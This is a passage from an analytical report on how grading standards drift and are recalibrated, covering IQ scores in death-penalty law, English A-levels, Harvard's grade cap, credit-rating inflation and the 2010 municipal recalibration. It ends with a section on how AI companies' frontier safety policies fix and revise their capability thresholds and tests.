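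The Supreme Court has not settled that question. In May 2026 it also left open how courts should combine several IQ scores, when it dismissed without a ruling a case it had agreed to hear. The case concerned Joseph Smith, who is on Alabama's death row and had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama suggested several ways to combine them, including the median (74), the average (74.6) and the highest score alone (78). All three results are above 70. The only figure below 70 is 69, the bottom of the range around his lowest score.

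In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), Justice Sotomayor noted in her concurrence to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision that the parties agreed there was no single correct method. Even the direction of the adjustment is disputed. Justice Alito argued in dissent that a person's higher scores are likely more indicative than the lower ones. The main professional association for intellectual disability told the Court that when all the scores are far below 100, the true figure may be lower still. The arithmetic gives the association some support, because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. If the tests correlate with one another at 0.8, an average of 74.6 across all five is about as rare as a 72 on a single test.

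The dismissal leaves in place a lower court's finding that Smith is intellectually disabled and cannot be executed. The trial judge called it a "close case" and relied on school records and testimony about daily life as well as the scores. That approach makes the exact score matter less, but two judges may weigh the same evidence differently. Alito complained that lower courts still lack "workable rules."

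### England's two-step return

School grades in England inflated suddenly when the government canceled exams in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Pupils ended up with grades based mainly on their teachers' judgment. The increase was large for A-levels, the exams that most university applicants take at 18.

| Year | How pupils got their grades | Share of A-level grades at A or A* in England |
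|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessments | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, graded about halfway back | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, graded close to the 2019 standard | 26.5% |

Ofqual, the exam regulator, chose to return to pre-pandemic grading in two steps so that the pupils of 2022, whose schooling had also suffered, would not face the whole drop in grades at once. This added another year in which an A meant something different, so a university comparing applicants from 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023 had to know the year of each applicant's grades.

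Exam boards set grade boundaries partly from how each year's pupils did in earlier exams. When grading returned to roughly its pre-pandemic proportions in 2023, Ofqual added some protection, so that a typical pupil who would have earned an A before the pandemic would be just as likely to earn one, even with slightly weaker work. This was probably fair to the pupils, but it means that an A may not have stood for the same quality of work in 2023 as in 2019, even though similar percentages of pupils earned one.

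England has an outside check on this. Since 2017 a sample of 16-year-olds in several hundred schools has taken the National Reference Test in English and mathematics. Most of its questions stay the same from year to year, schools do not keep them, and the results have no consequences for pupils or teachers, so it works both as a set of shared questions and as an audit test. Its mathematics results were weaker in 2022 than in 2020, which the proportion of top grades could not have revealed. But it covers only two subjects at 16, so it can't show whether the standard of, say, A-level history has changed.

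### Harvard's cap on A's

University course grades usually have no outside check. Each instructor sets and marks the work, and next year's students do different work for a different instructor. Harvard's student handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction," but nobody tests whether instructors apply that standard.

A's made up 24 percent of Harvard's undergraduate grades in 2005 and 60 percent in 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* gives 40 percent for 2015. Some of the rise may reflect better students, but without shared questions like those in the exam example above, Harvard can only guess how much came from better work and how much from easier marking. Few of its professors seem to think that 60 percent of the work shows extraordinary distinction.

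In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 for a cap, starting in fall 2027. In each course, A's may go to no more than 20 percent of the students plus four. The four extra A's matter most in small classes:

| Students in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

Supporters expect A's to fall to about a third of all grades, roughly the 2010 level, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. Instructors can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to award honors and prizes by average percentile rank (a student's average standing among classmates) instead of grade-point average. The rank will not appear on transcripts.

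Two other colleges tried limits and gave them up:

| College | Limit |
|---|---|
| Princeton, 2004 to 2014 | Grades from A− to A+ should make up less than 35 percent of grades in each department's courses |
| Wellesley, from 2004 | The average grade should not exceed B+ in lower-level courses with at least ten students |
| Harvard, from fall 2027 | A's limited to 20 percent of a course plus four, with no limit on A−'s |

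Princeton's limit reduced the share of grades in the A range from about 47 percent before the policy to about 40 percent by 2010, still above the target. Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* reports that the college's own review found no measurable harm to graduates' competitiveness, but that both colleges rolled back their limits amid concerns about stress and quotas. Grades at Princeton then rose again.

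*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014), by three of the college's economists, compares departments that had to lower their grades with the economics and science departments, which already graded hard enough to comply. Grades fell in the departments that had to change, but those departments also lost enrollments and majors, students rated their professors lower, and the gap between racial groups' grades widened. Harvard's cap covers every department, which should give students less reason to switch subjects. They may still look for small classes, where a larger share can get an A. Instructors can also give an A− to everyone who misses the A, which would bunch grades just below the cap.

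Richard Thomas, a classicist who opposed the cap, feared that it would create cut-throat competition in small classes that depend on working together. Alison Frank Johnson, a historian who also opposed it, told the Boston broadcaster GBH that she uses grades to get students to do their best work, not to rank them, and asked why the share who excel should be fixed in advance.

As her objection implies, a quota can't show whether a whole class has got better or worse. A cap does make an A separate the best students in a class from the rest again, which may be all that employers and graduate schools need when choosing among applicants from the same year. But the instructor of next year's class of 150 can award up to 34 As even if the work is much better, or if it is much worse, perhaps because students have handed their essays to an AI system. Average percentile rank can't inflate at all, since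 one student can rise only if another falls, and for that reason it can't show a class-wide change either. This limitation would be serious for a danger threshold. A rule that flagged the top fifth of AI models would flag some even if all were harmless and pass most even if all were dangerous.

Harvard will review the policy after three years. If the reviewers only count A's, they will probably conclude that the cap has worked, because the cap itself limits the number. The university could test whether an A still represents the same quality of work by having examiners mark essays from 2010 and 2030 together, without telling them when each was written.

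## What happened when bond ratings drifted and were recalibrated?

Bond ratings have an outside check that university grades lack, since investors can count how many bonds of each grade default. The ratings still drifted in both directions. Rating agencies seem to have become stricter with ordinary US companies over several decades, but before the 2008 financial crisis they were far too generous with bonds backed by mortgages. Two of the three main agencies also graded American states and cities on a separate, harsher scale until 2010, when they converted tens of thousands of ratings within a few weeks.

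### What a rating means

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of the risk that a borrower will not pay. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B, with pluses and minuses in between. Moody's writes the same scale as Aaa, Aa1, Aa2, Aa3, A1 and so on. Each of the roughly twenty steps is called a notch.

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) explains that S&P rates the probability of default, while Moody's rates the expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors lose in a default. Suppose one bond has a 2 percent chance of default and would lose 60 percent of its value if it defaults, while another has a 3 percent chance and would lose 20 percent. The first bond is safer by S&P's measure, but the second is safer by Moody's because its expected loss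 is 0.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the first.

Agencies often describe ratings as a relative ranking of borrowers from safer to riskier, but they have also promised to tie ratings to expected default rates. Ashcraft and colleagues quote Moody's as aiming for "stable expected default rates across rating categories and time."

Many rules use letter ratings as thresholds. The best known is the line between BBB− and BB+, which separates investment grade from speculative grade, or junk. Regulation discourages insurance companies from holding bonds below this line, according to the Review of Finance's summary of a paper by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, banks need less capital for higher-rated bonds. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* gives the weights for government debt,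 which range from zero for AAA to AA− up to 150 percent below B−. These weights multiply a basic requirement of 8 percent, so a bank needs no capital for $100 million of the safest bonds and $12 million for the same amount of the riskiest. (US bank regulators have since taken ratings out of their own capital rules.) Investors also write minimum ratings into their contracts with fund managers, and *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management* finds that this became more common, even after 2008.

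### Stricter with companies

The average rating of US companies fell for decades, which could mean that the companies had become riskier or that the agencies had tightened their standards. Blume, Lim and Mackinlay (1998), in *The Declining Credit Quality of U.S. Corporate Debt*, followed a panel of companies from 1978 to 1995 and concluded that stricter standards explained at least part of the fall.

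Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2011), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, extended the test to 2009 with S&P's ratings. They estimated how a rating depends on a company's debt, profits, size, volatility and other characteristics, and added a term for each year to measure how ratings changed for companies with the same characteristics. Compared with 1985, such a company would have been rated about one notch lower by 1995, two by 2001 and three by 2006. A company that earned AAA in 1985 would have got AA− in 2009, and one that earned BBB would have dropped below investment grade. For a company with average characteristics, the estimated chance of a junk rating rose from 18 to 81 percent.

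These figures hold companies' accounts constant, but not necessarily their risk. If competition or deregulation had made companies with the same balance sheet riskier, the agencies would have been right to lower their ratings. Default rates can settle this, because defaults at each grade should have fallen if the tightening was unwarranted. In the 2011 draft, the researchers saw no such trend and warned that the business cycle would hide one. In the final version, Baghai and colleagues used Moody's rating categories and found a significant decline in defaults, both above and below the investment-grade line. A BBB rating therefore probably came to mean less risk than it used to, so every rule that required one became stricter without anyone amending it.

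Investors only partly adjusted for the tighter rating standards. In one of the 2011 estimates, each notch down added 74 basis points (0.74 percentage points) to a company's borrowing cost, but investors took off about 9.5 basis points if the company was rated one notch lower than the old standards implied. Other versions of the estimate put this discount at up to a third of the added cost. The companies hurt most by the tightening also borrowed less.

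Other researchers dispute how far the tightening went. Jorion, Shi and Zhang (2009), in *Tightening credit standards*, found no downward trend among speculative-grade companies. Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, found that speculative-grade standards loosened from 1985 to 2002 while investment-grade standards tightened. Alp also found that ratings then fell by 1.5 notches between 2002 and 2007 for companies with unchanged characteristics. *The myth of tightening credit rating standards in the market* traces most of the apparent trend to two stock-market measures in the model, company value and share-price volatility. It finds little sign of tightening when its model compares each company with the average company of the day.

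That result may not show that the agencies kept their standards constant. If they judge companies against the current average, the risk behind each letter will change whenever the average company does. The fall in defaults that Baghai and colleagues report is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on which company characteristics researchers choose.

### Too generous with mortgage securities

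A bank that turns mortgages into bonds pools thousands of loans and sells claims on the payments in layers. The bottom layer absorbs the first losses and the top layer the last, so the top can be safer than the average loan in the pool. If the pool holds $1 billion of mortgages and a rating agency gives AAA to the top $850 million, losses must exceed 15 percent of the pool before the AAA bonds lose money. This 15 percent cushion is called subordination. When the loans get worse, the agency has to require more subordination to keep the risk of AAA bonds the same.

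Ashcraft and colleagues examined 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90 percent of the market in riskier home loans without a government-backed guarantee. They predicted each pool's defaults from facts known at the time, then checked whether the cushions rose with the predicted defaults. Adjusted for loan risk, the cushions grew thicker from 2001 to 2004 and thinner from early 2005 to mid-2007. In the second period the loans deteriorated markedly, but the share of each deal with a high rating stayed flat. The agencies later cut the ratings of securities issued since 2005 by three to ten notches on average, depending on the year of issue.

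The agencies blamed an unprecedented fall in house prices that hardly anyone had foreseen. That surely explains some of the data, but not all of it. Deals with many "low-doc" loans, where borrowers did not have to prove their income, did worse than other deals with the same cushion against losses. This was true even of earlier deals that the crisis barely touched, and some of the difference was visible before the crisis began.

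Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) applied the same layering to pools of bonds and other debts, often including mortgage securities. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often rated a larger share of the deal AAA than its own model supported. The agency tended to add more when the model supported a smaller AAA share, and the deals with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA. With both problems combined, the average AAA layer had the protection of a BBB. An auditor with access to the files could have found this before any defaults occurred.

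Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund compared Moody's ratings across types of bond from 1980 to 2010. If an A meant the same everywhere, these five-year default rates would be similar:

| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted |
|---|---|
| US municipal | 0% |
| National governments | 0% |
| Companies | 0.51% |
| Financial firms | 4.13% |
| Structured finance (mortgage securities, CDOs and the like) | 26.97% |

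The municipal figure comes from a sample, and one crisis accounts for much of the structured-finance figure. Even so, the difference is too wide for bad luck alone to explain. Money and Banking describes simulations in which a bank judged the risk of a structured portfolio by the default record of companies with the same ratings. The bank's losses averaged 99 percent of its capital.

### When the borrower pays for the grade

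The borrower usually chooses the agency and pays its fee, so a generous agency can win business from a strict one. Cornaggia and her co-authors think this conflict of interest is the most likely explanation for the gaps in the table, because the most generous ratings went to whichever type of bond was earning the agencies the most money. In 2005, structured finance earned Moody's about 2.5 times as much as company bonds.

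More detailed evidence also suggests that agencies favored issuers who brought them more business. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities later fell further in price. In India, the regulator makes agencies disclose whether they sell other services to the companies they rate. Money and Banking reports a study by Baghai and Becker in which agencies that sold such services to a company rated it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. The companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same broad rating, so the higher ratings did not simply reflect favorable information the agencies had learned about them.

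An issuer can also collect several ratings and publish only the best, much as a mortgage lender can now use whichever credit score is higher. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA layers of CDOs were more likely to default if both Moody's and S&P had rated them than if only one had. If selective publication were the only problem, the layers with two ratings should have been safer, because two agencies had judged them AAA. It seems that the agencies were also adjusting their standards to match each other.

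However, companies also pay for their ratings, and agencies apparently became stricter with them, so payment by the borrower cannot be enough by itself to cause inflation. Baghai and colleagues point to theoretical work on two further conditions: how heavily regulators rely on the ratings and how complex the product is. An agency is most tempted to inflate a rating when buyers want it for regulatory reasons and cannot easily check it themselves.

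### Why cities had their own scale

American states and cities seldom default, because they can raise taxes and usually find a way out of a crisis. If Moody's had rated them by expected loss, most would have bunched near the top. Its municipal scale instead measured how likely a government was to become so distressed that it needed extraordinary help from a higher level of government. This spread their ratings out, and Moody's said it suited municipal bond investors, who are very cautious.

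But it also meant that a city was typically safer than a company with the same rating. Bond Case Briefs' *Muni Default History Poses a Ratings Riddle* (2015) reports figures from S&P, which said it had only ever used one scale. Over ten years, 0.42 percent of municipal bonds in the BBB range defaulted, compared with 0.87 percent of AAA company bonds. Moody's argued that sophisticated investors understood the difference, according to Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011). Critics replied that the separate scales raised cities' interest costs and pushed them into buying bond insurance.

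Political pressure grew in 2008. The Bond Buyer's *Moody's to Recalibrate Ratings on Taxable Munis, Swap Obligations* reports that Moody's and Fitch prepared to recalibrate their municipal ratings, then postponed the change in October as markets collapsed. S&P maintained that it had nothing to recalibrate, but that year it upgraded more than 2,000 municipal borrowers, citing a new study of defaults.

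### The 2010 conversion table

Moody's converted its ratings between April 16 and May 10, 2010, and Fitch converted its own on two dates in April. According to Moody's guidance (2010), senior analysts from across the agency compared representative cities, states and hospitals with companies, banks and foreign governments already on the global scale. They considered financial strength, likely outside support and the quality of government as well as past defaults. From these comparisons they derived a rule for each type of bond, then applied the rules to about 70,000 ratings. Where a rule allowed two outcomes, analysts decided case by case.

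Ratings rose by zero to three notches, depending on the old rating and the type of bond. Moody's left most ratings of hospitals, housing and private universities unchanged. The table shows the new ratings for three other types. A government backs a general obligation bond with its taxing power.

| Old rating | General obligation | Special taxes, mass transit | Public universities |
|---|---|---|---|
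| Aaa | Aaa | Aaa | Aaa |
| Aa1 | Aaa or Aa1 | Aaa | Aaa or Aa1 |
| Aa2 | Aa1 | Aa1 | Aa1 |
| Aa3 | Aa2 | Aa2 | Aa2 |
| A1 | Aa2 | Aa3 | Aa3 |
| A2 | Aa3 | A1 | A1 |
| A3 | A1 | A2 | A2 |
| Baa1 | A1 | A3 | A3 |
| Baa2 | A2 | Baa2 | Baa1 |
| Baa3 | A3 or Baa1 | Baa3 | Baa2 |
| Ba1 and below | No change | No change | No change |

Moody's conversion was far more careful than Fannie Mae's uniform 20 points for every borrower, but it lost information. Among general obligation bonds, an old A3 rose two notches to A1, and an old Baa1 rose three notches to the same A1. Old A1 and Aa3 both became Aa2. Investors could no longer distinguish those borrowers by their Moody's rating alone.

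No bond crossed the investment-grade line, because ratings below it did not change. A general obligation bond with an old rating of Baa3 went from one notch above junk to three or four. The recalibration therefore did not change which bonds were open to investors limited to investment grade, but those limited to bonds rated A or better could now buy many that had been off limits the day before.

Moody's insisted that the recalibration was not an upgrade. It left the changes out of its upgrade statistics and did not write to the borrowers. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About The Recalibration Of U.S. Municipal Ratings* (2010) did concede that the meaning of the ratings had changed. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Municipal Securities Issuers May Need to File Material Event Notices* warned that borrowers might still have to report the recalibration to investors like any other rating change.

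### How investors reacted

If the recalibration changed only the labels, and Moody's had published the conversion beforehand, bond prices should not have moved. *The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2015) treated the recalibration as a natural experiment, comparing local governments whose Moody's ratings rose with others whose ratings did not, for three years before and three years after. As a check, it used S&P's ratings of the same bonds, which showed no significant difference between the groups, so in S&P's opinion the governments with higher Moody's ratings had not become safer.

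The upgraded governments' borrowing costs fell anyway, by about 40 basis points more than those of governments that were not upgraded, and the volume of their new bonds grew by about 22 percent more. On an average issue of $4.5 million, a 40-basis-point reduction saves $18,000 a year. The upgraded governments also hired more people. In the published version, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) estimate that each extra dollar these governments spent raised local income by $1.90, and that each job cost $20,000 a year.

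The direction of these effects is convincing, but their sizes are less certain. Top-rated borrowers could not be upgraded, so they were in the comparison group, and the three years before the change included the financial crisis, when investors shunned weaker borrowers. Some of the later fall in yields may have happened because investors returned to those borrowers. S&P's unchanged ratings do not rule that out.

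Kriz and Xiao (2017), in *The Impact of Rating Recalibration on Municipal Bond Yield Spreads*, tested the agencies' claim that the change would be "yield neutral" and appeared to find the opposite. The extra yield on municipal bonds rated Aaa, Aa and A, compared with risk-free debt, rose by about 15 basis points, with no significant change for Baa. But they tracked rating categories, and recalibration had changed which bonds were in each category. Suppose Aa bonds paid 50 basis points above risk-free debt, A bonds paid 80, and an equal number of A bonds then moved up into Aa. The Aa average would rise to 65 although no bond's yield had changed. Even if the extra yield on the promoted bonds fell to 70, the average would still rise to 60. The two studies may therefore be compatible, with investors accepting lower yields on promoted bonds, but not as low as on bonds already in the higher category.

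Regulation gave investors one reason to value the higher ratings, because a higher rating can reduce the capital that a bank or insurer must hold. In *Credit ratings and the cost of municipal financing*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) found that ratings mattered even apart from regulation, which they took as a sign that investors still rely on them for information. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* objects that the change gave investors almost no new information, because Moody's had discussed its purpose since 2002 and had published the method before applying it. On this reading, investors were responding to the letter itself. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* found that yields fell mainly on debt held by individual investors, which supports the objection because they are the least likely to have read a table converting old ratings to new ones.

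Some investors had understood Moody's old scale quite well. Benson and Marks (2022), in *The interest cost of split-rated municipal bonds before and after Moody's recalibration*, studied bonds that Moody's and S&P rated differently. Before the 2010 recalibration, a city whose S&P rating was below its Moody's rating paid no significant interest penalty, apparently because buyers knew that Moody's rated more strictly. Afterwards such a city did pay a penalty. Bidders now treated the two agencies' ratings as roughly equivalent, which was the purpose of the recalibration.

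Borrowers and agencies changed their behavior too. Gillette, Samuels and Zhou (2021) found in *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* that upgraded municipalities published less financial information. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2022) found in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?* that incumbent parties gained votes, partly because voters seem to have read the higher rating as a sign of good management. Moody's and Fitch collected larger fees and gained market share after the change. Inflating ratings would have rewarded them in the same way as this justified correction did, so one cannot tell from an agency's profits whether it has corrected its ratings or inflated them.

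### Default triggers and stress scenarios

The Basel rules contain a device for noticing when a grade has slipped. Bank supervisors take all the borrowers to whom an agency gave a certain grade and count the share that default within three years. They compare that share with three benchmarks:

| Grade | Long-run average expected | Monitoring level | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA | 0.10% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
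| A | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| BBB | 1.00% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| BB | 7.50% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| B | 20.00% | 28.6% | 35.0% |

If defaults exceed the monitoring level, the supervisor asks the agency for an explanation. If they exceed the trigger level two years in a row and the cause doesn't look temporary, the supervisor presumes that the agency's standards are too loose and assigns the grade a higher capital weight, so the agency can keep its letter grades.

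The wide margins allow for recessions, but they also let much drift go undetected. An agency's BBB default rate could double from 1 to 2 percent without reaching even the monitoring level. The test is also slow. A bond rated in early 2005 has no three-year record until 2008, and a second bad year takes the count into 2009, long after the mortgage boom had ended. If a small agency rates only 50 companies BBB, two defaults put it at 4 percent, which is over the trigger but could easily be chance. Finally, the trigger catches only grades that have become too risky, so it would never have flagged the harsh municipal scale or the tightening of corporate ratings.

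In 2009, S&P added a different kind of anchor by describing the economic stress that a borrower of each grade should survive. AAA corresponds to the Great Depression, when US output fell by more than a quarter and unemployment reached about 25 percent, and BBB to a moderate recession with unemployment of around 10 percent. Analysts can apply the same test to a city, a carmaker or a pool of mortgages without waiting for defaults, which would make the method usable for AI risks that have no equivalent of a default record.

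A stress scenario fixes the severity of the test, but the agency still has to estimate how a borrower would fare in it, and that estimate is the weak point. S&P's president, defending the mortgage ratings, said that the company had used data going back to the Great Depression and had still not allowed for so steep a fall in house prices. Brookings Institution's *A Real Fix for Credit Ratings* (2014) proposed reducing the agencies' discretion by having a regulator standardize and publish the rating scale for structured finance.

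### Private ratings at US insurers

American life insurers now hold a lot of debt with private ratings, which an agency shows to the investors in a deal but does not publish. State regulators use those ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states write common rules, compared the private ratings of 109 securities with their own grades. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average.

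The dispute sharpened in 2025, when the Bank for International Settlements warned that smaller rating firms had commercial reasons to inflate ratings and the chairman of UBS accused insurers of shopping among agencies. As before the mortgage failures, the debt is complex and buyers need a rating for regulatory purposes, but this time outsiders cannot see the ratings. Still, the NAIC's staff may be too harsh, as Moody's was with cities, and only defaults can show which of the two opinions is right.

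Since January 2026, NAIC staff have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own view by three notches or more. An agency could therefore rate every bond two notches above the staff's view and never face a challenge.

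## What do AI companies' safety policies fix in advance, and what have they since changed?

Regulators can challenge a rating agency's grades, though slowly, but an AI company with a frontier safety policy sets its own thresholds, tests its own models, judges the results and can then rewrite the policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. Its public changelog lists the changes, usually with a reason, and is probably the fullest record of what happens to such thresholds as models approach them.

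### The ability, the test and the response

A policy can fix which ability would make a model dangerous, which test serves as a proxy for that ability, and what the company will do once a model has it. A licensing exam can keep the same description of a competent candidate for decades while its questions change, as long as someone checks each new version against that description.

The latest safety policies of the three best-known developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company plans to revise its framework, but OpenAI still used Version 2 to classify a new model in September 2026.

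| Company | Ability | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four described levels: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Left open | The company's own plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Benchmarks and expert assessments that the company chooses at the time | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, before release at High and also during development at Critical |
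| Google DeepMind | "Critical" levels for misuse and automated research, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds that the company can adjust | Protections that the company may choose once a model reaches the level |

All three policies describe in words the abilities that require new safeguards, rather than setting a test score, and this leaves room for judgment. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Testers must decide how many systems count as "many" and which are "hardened".

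The companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed them among abilities to watch, and the four thresholds in version 3.4 do not include them. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's highest level in cybersecurity without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Google DeepMind is the most open about changing its tests. A model should reach an alert threshold before it reaches the critical level, which leaves a margin of safety. If progress speeds up, the company may adjust the threshold to keep that margin. It may also update the threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This can be a proper correction, but Google DeepMind has no count of defaults to justify it, as a lender would, only its own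 assessment and the opinions of any experts it consults.

The responses are defined even less precisely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of Version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic's first policy contained several numbers that the company dropped in October 2024. One was a sixfold buffer. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute it needed to be dangerous. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic also had to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so a model that only just passed one round of tests would have at most two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next.

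Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the fourfold interval but replaced the buffer with an informal estimate of how much further a model might improve. Anthropic said the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise margin. The company also replaced a rule about spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation with a standard of matching the effort it would expect from an attacker. The new standard could require more or less than 1 percent, and it is much harder for an outsider to check.

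With the same update, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, which the update removed. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

The table classifies the main changes. A clarification leaves the threshold where it was, and a correction moves it to where the company thinks the danger lies. Tightening and loosening describe how a change affects what the company must do, so a correction can also be a tightening or a loosening. The reasons listed are Anthropic's, and the classification is this report's judgment.

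| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to sustain and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only more testing | At the level first chosen, this ability did not call for them | Correction, loosening |
| 2.0 | The company must argue that a model is far from each threshold, instead of running preset tests | Preset tests may miss new risks or be too cautious | Tighter burden of proof, looser test |
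| 2.0 | No fixed buffer or elicitation budget | Fixed methods go out of date | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Up to six months of improvements between full tests, instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to hasty testing | Loosening |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress could outrun safety testing | Tightening |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Loosening |
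| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the likelier danger | Loosening |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The safeguards that the whole industry would need become recommendations | A company that pauses alone may leave less careful ones in front | Loosening |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" AI progress refers to capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Mostly clarification |
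| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | To follow the threat of concern more closely | Correction, direction unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress does not cross the automated-research threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold is for runaway acceleration | Correction, loosening |

The replacement of preset tests is the hardest change to classify. Under the old method, outsiders could know in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold, but a dangerous model might pass a badly chosen test. Under the new method, the company must prove its case with the best evidence available at the time. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. This is a good reason to let the tests change, but the company could still have published each new test and its pass mark before using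 it.

Changes to the abilities that define a threshold are easy to mistake for editing. In version 2.2, a model reached the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In version 3.4, that threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages." In version 2.2, a model reached the higher threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. In version 3.4, it must enable a well-funded team to do work, from design to use, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The higher threshold is now wider because the team need not belong to a state, but replacing a specialist seems harder than helping a program. Nobody can tell which version of the threshold a model would reach first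 without judging a set of models by both.

Not every recent change loosened the policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### When the tests run out

Suppose that any person or model able to make a biological weapon would score at least 80 on a quick test of laboratory knowledge, but so would many people who could never make one. A model that scores 60 can't make a weapon, while a model that scores 90 may be dangerous or may only know the textbooks. The test can therefore only rule out the ability to make a weapon, and once every new model scores above 80, it can't rule that out for any of them.

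Anthropic (2026), explaining version 3.0 of its safety policy, described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. The company supported a large trial with real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Lenders also wait two years for a default record, but they are still dealing with the same borrowers when it arrives.

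Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under this rule. It had not established that the model could give a novice significant help with a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

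OpenAI followed the same reasoning in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It treated the model as having reached the High level in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out.

The rule errs toward unnecessary safeguards, which is the less harmful mistake, but it also changes where the threshold lies in practice. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 50, and the available tests can prove a model safe only up to 40. Safeguards then start at 40. If the tests get worse at clearing strong models, the effective threshold falls to 35 or 30, and if someone invents a better test, it rises again, without any change to the policy. A company that finds the safeguards expensive therefore has a legitimate reason to invest in better tests, but it may also be tempted to accept their results too easily.

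Treating a model as dangerous also does little to persuade others that it is. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action.

Testers can resolve ambiguity about a model's abilities quickly when they can try the dangerous act itself. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1 the company had concluded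 that the model did meet the threshold. It released Astra two days later with added safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Ambiguity about biological abilities may last much longer, because testers can't build and release a pathogen the way they can attack a browser in a closed environment.

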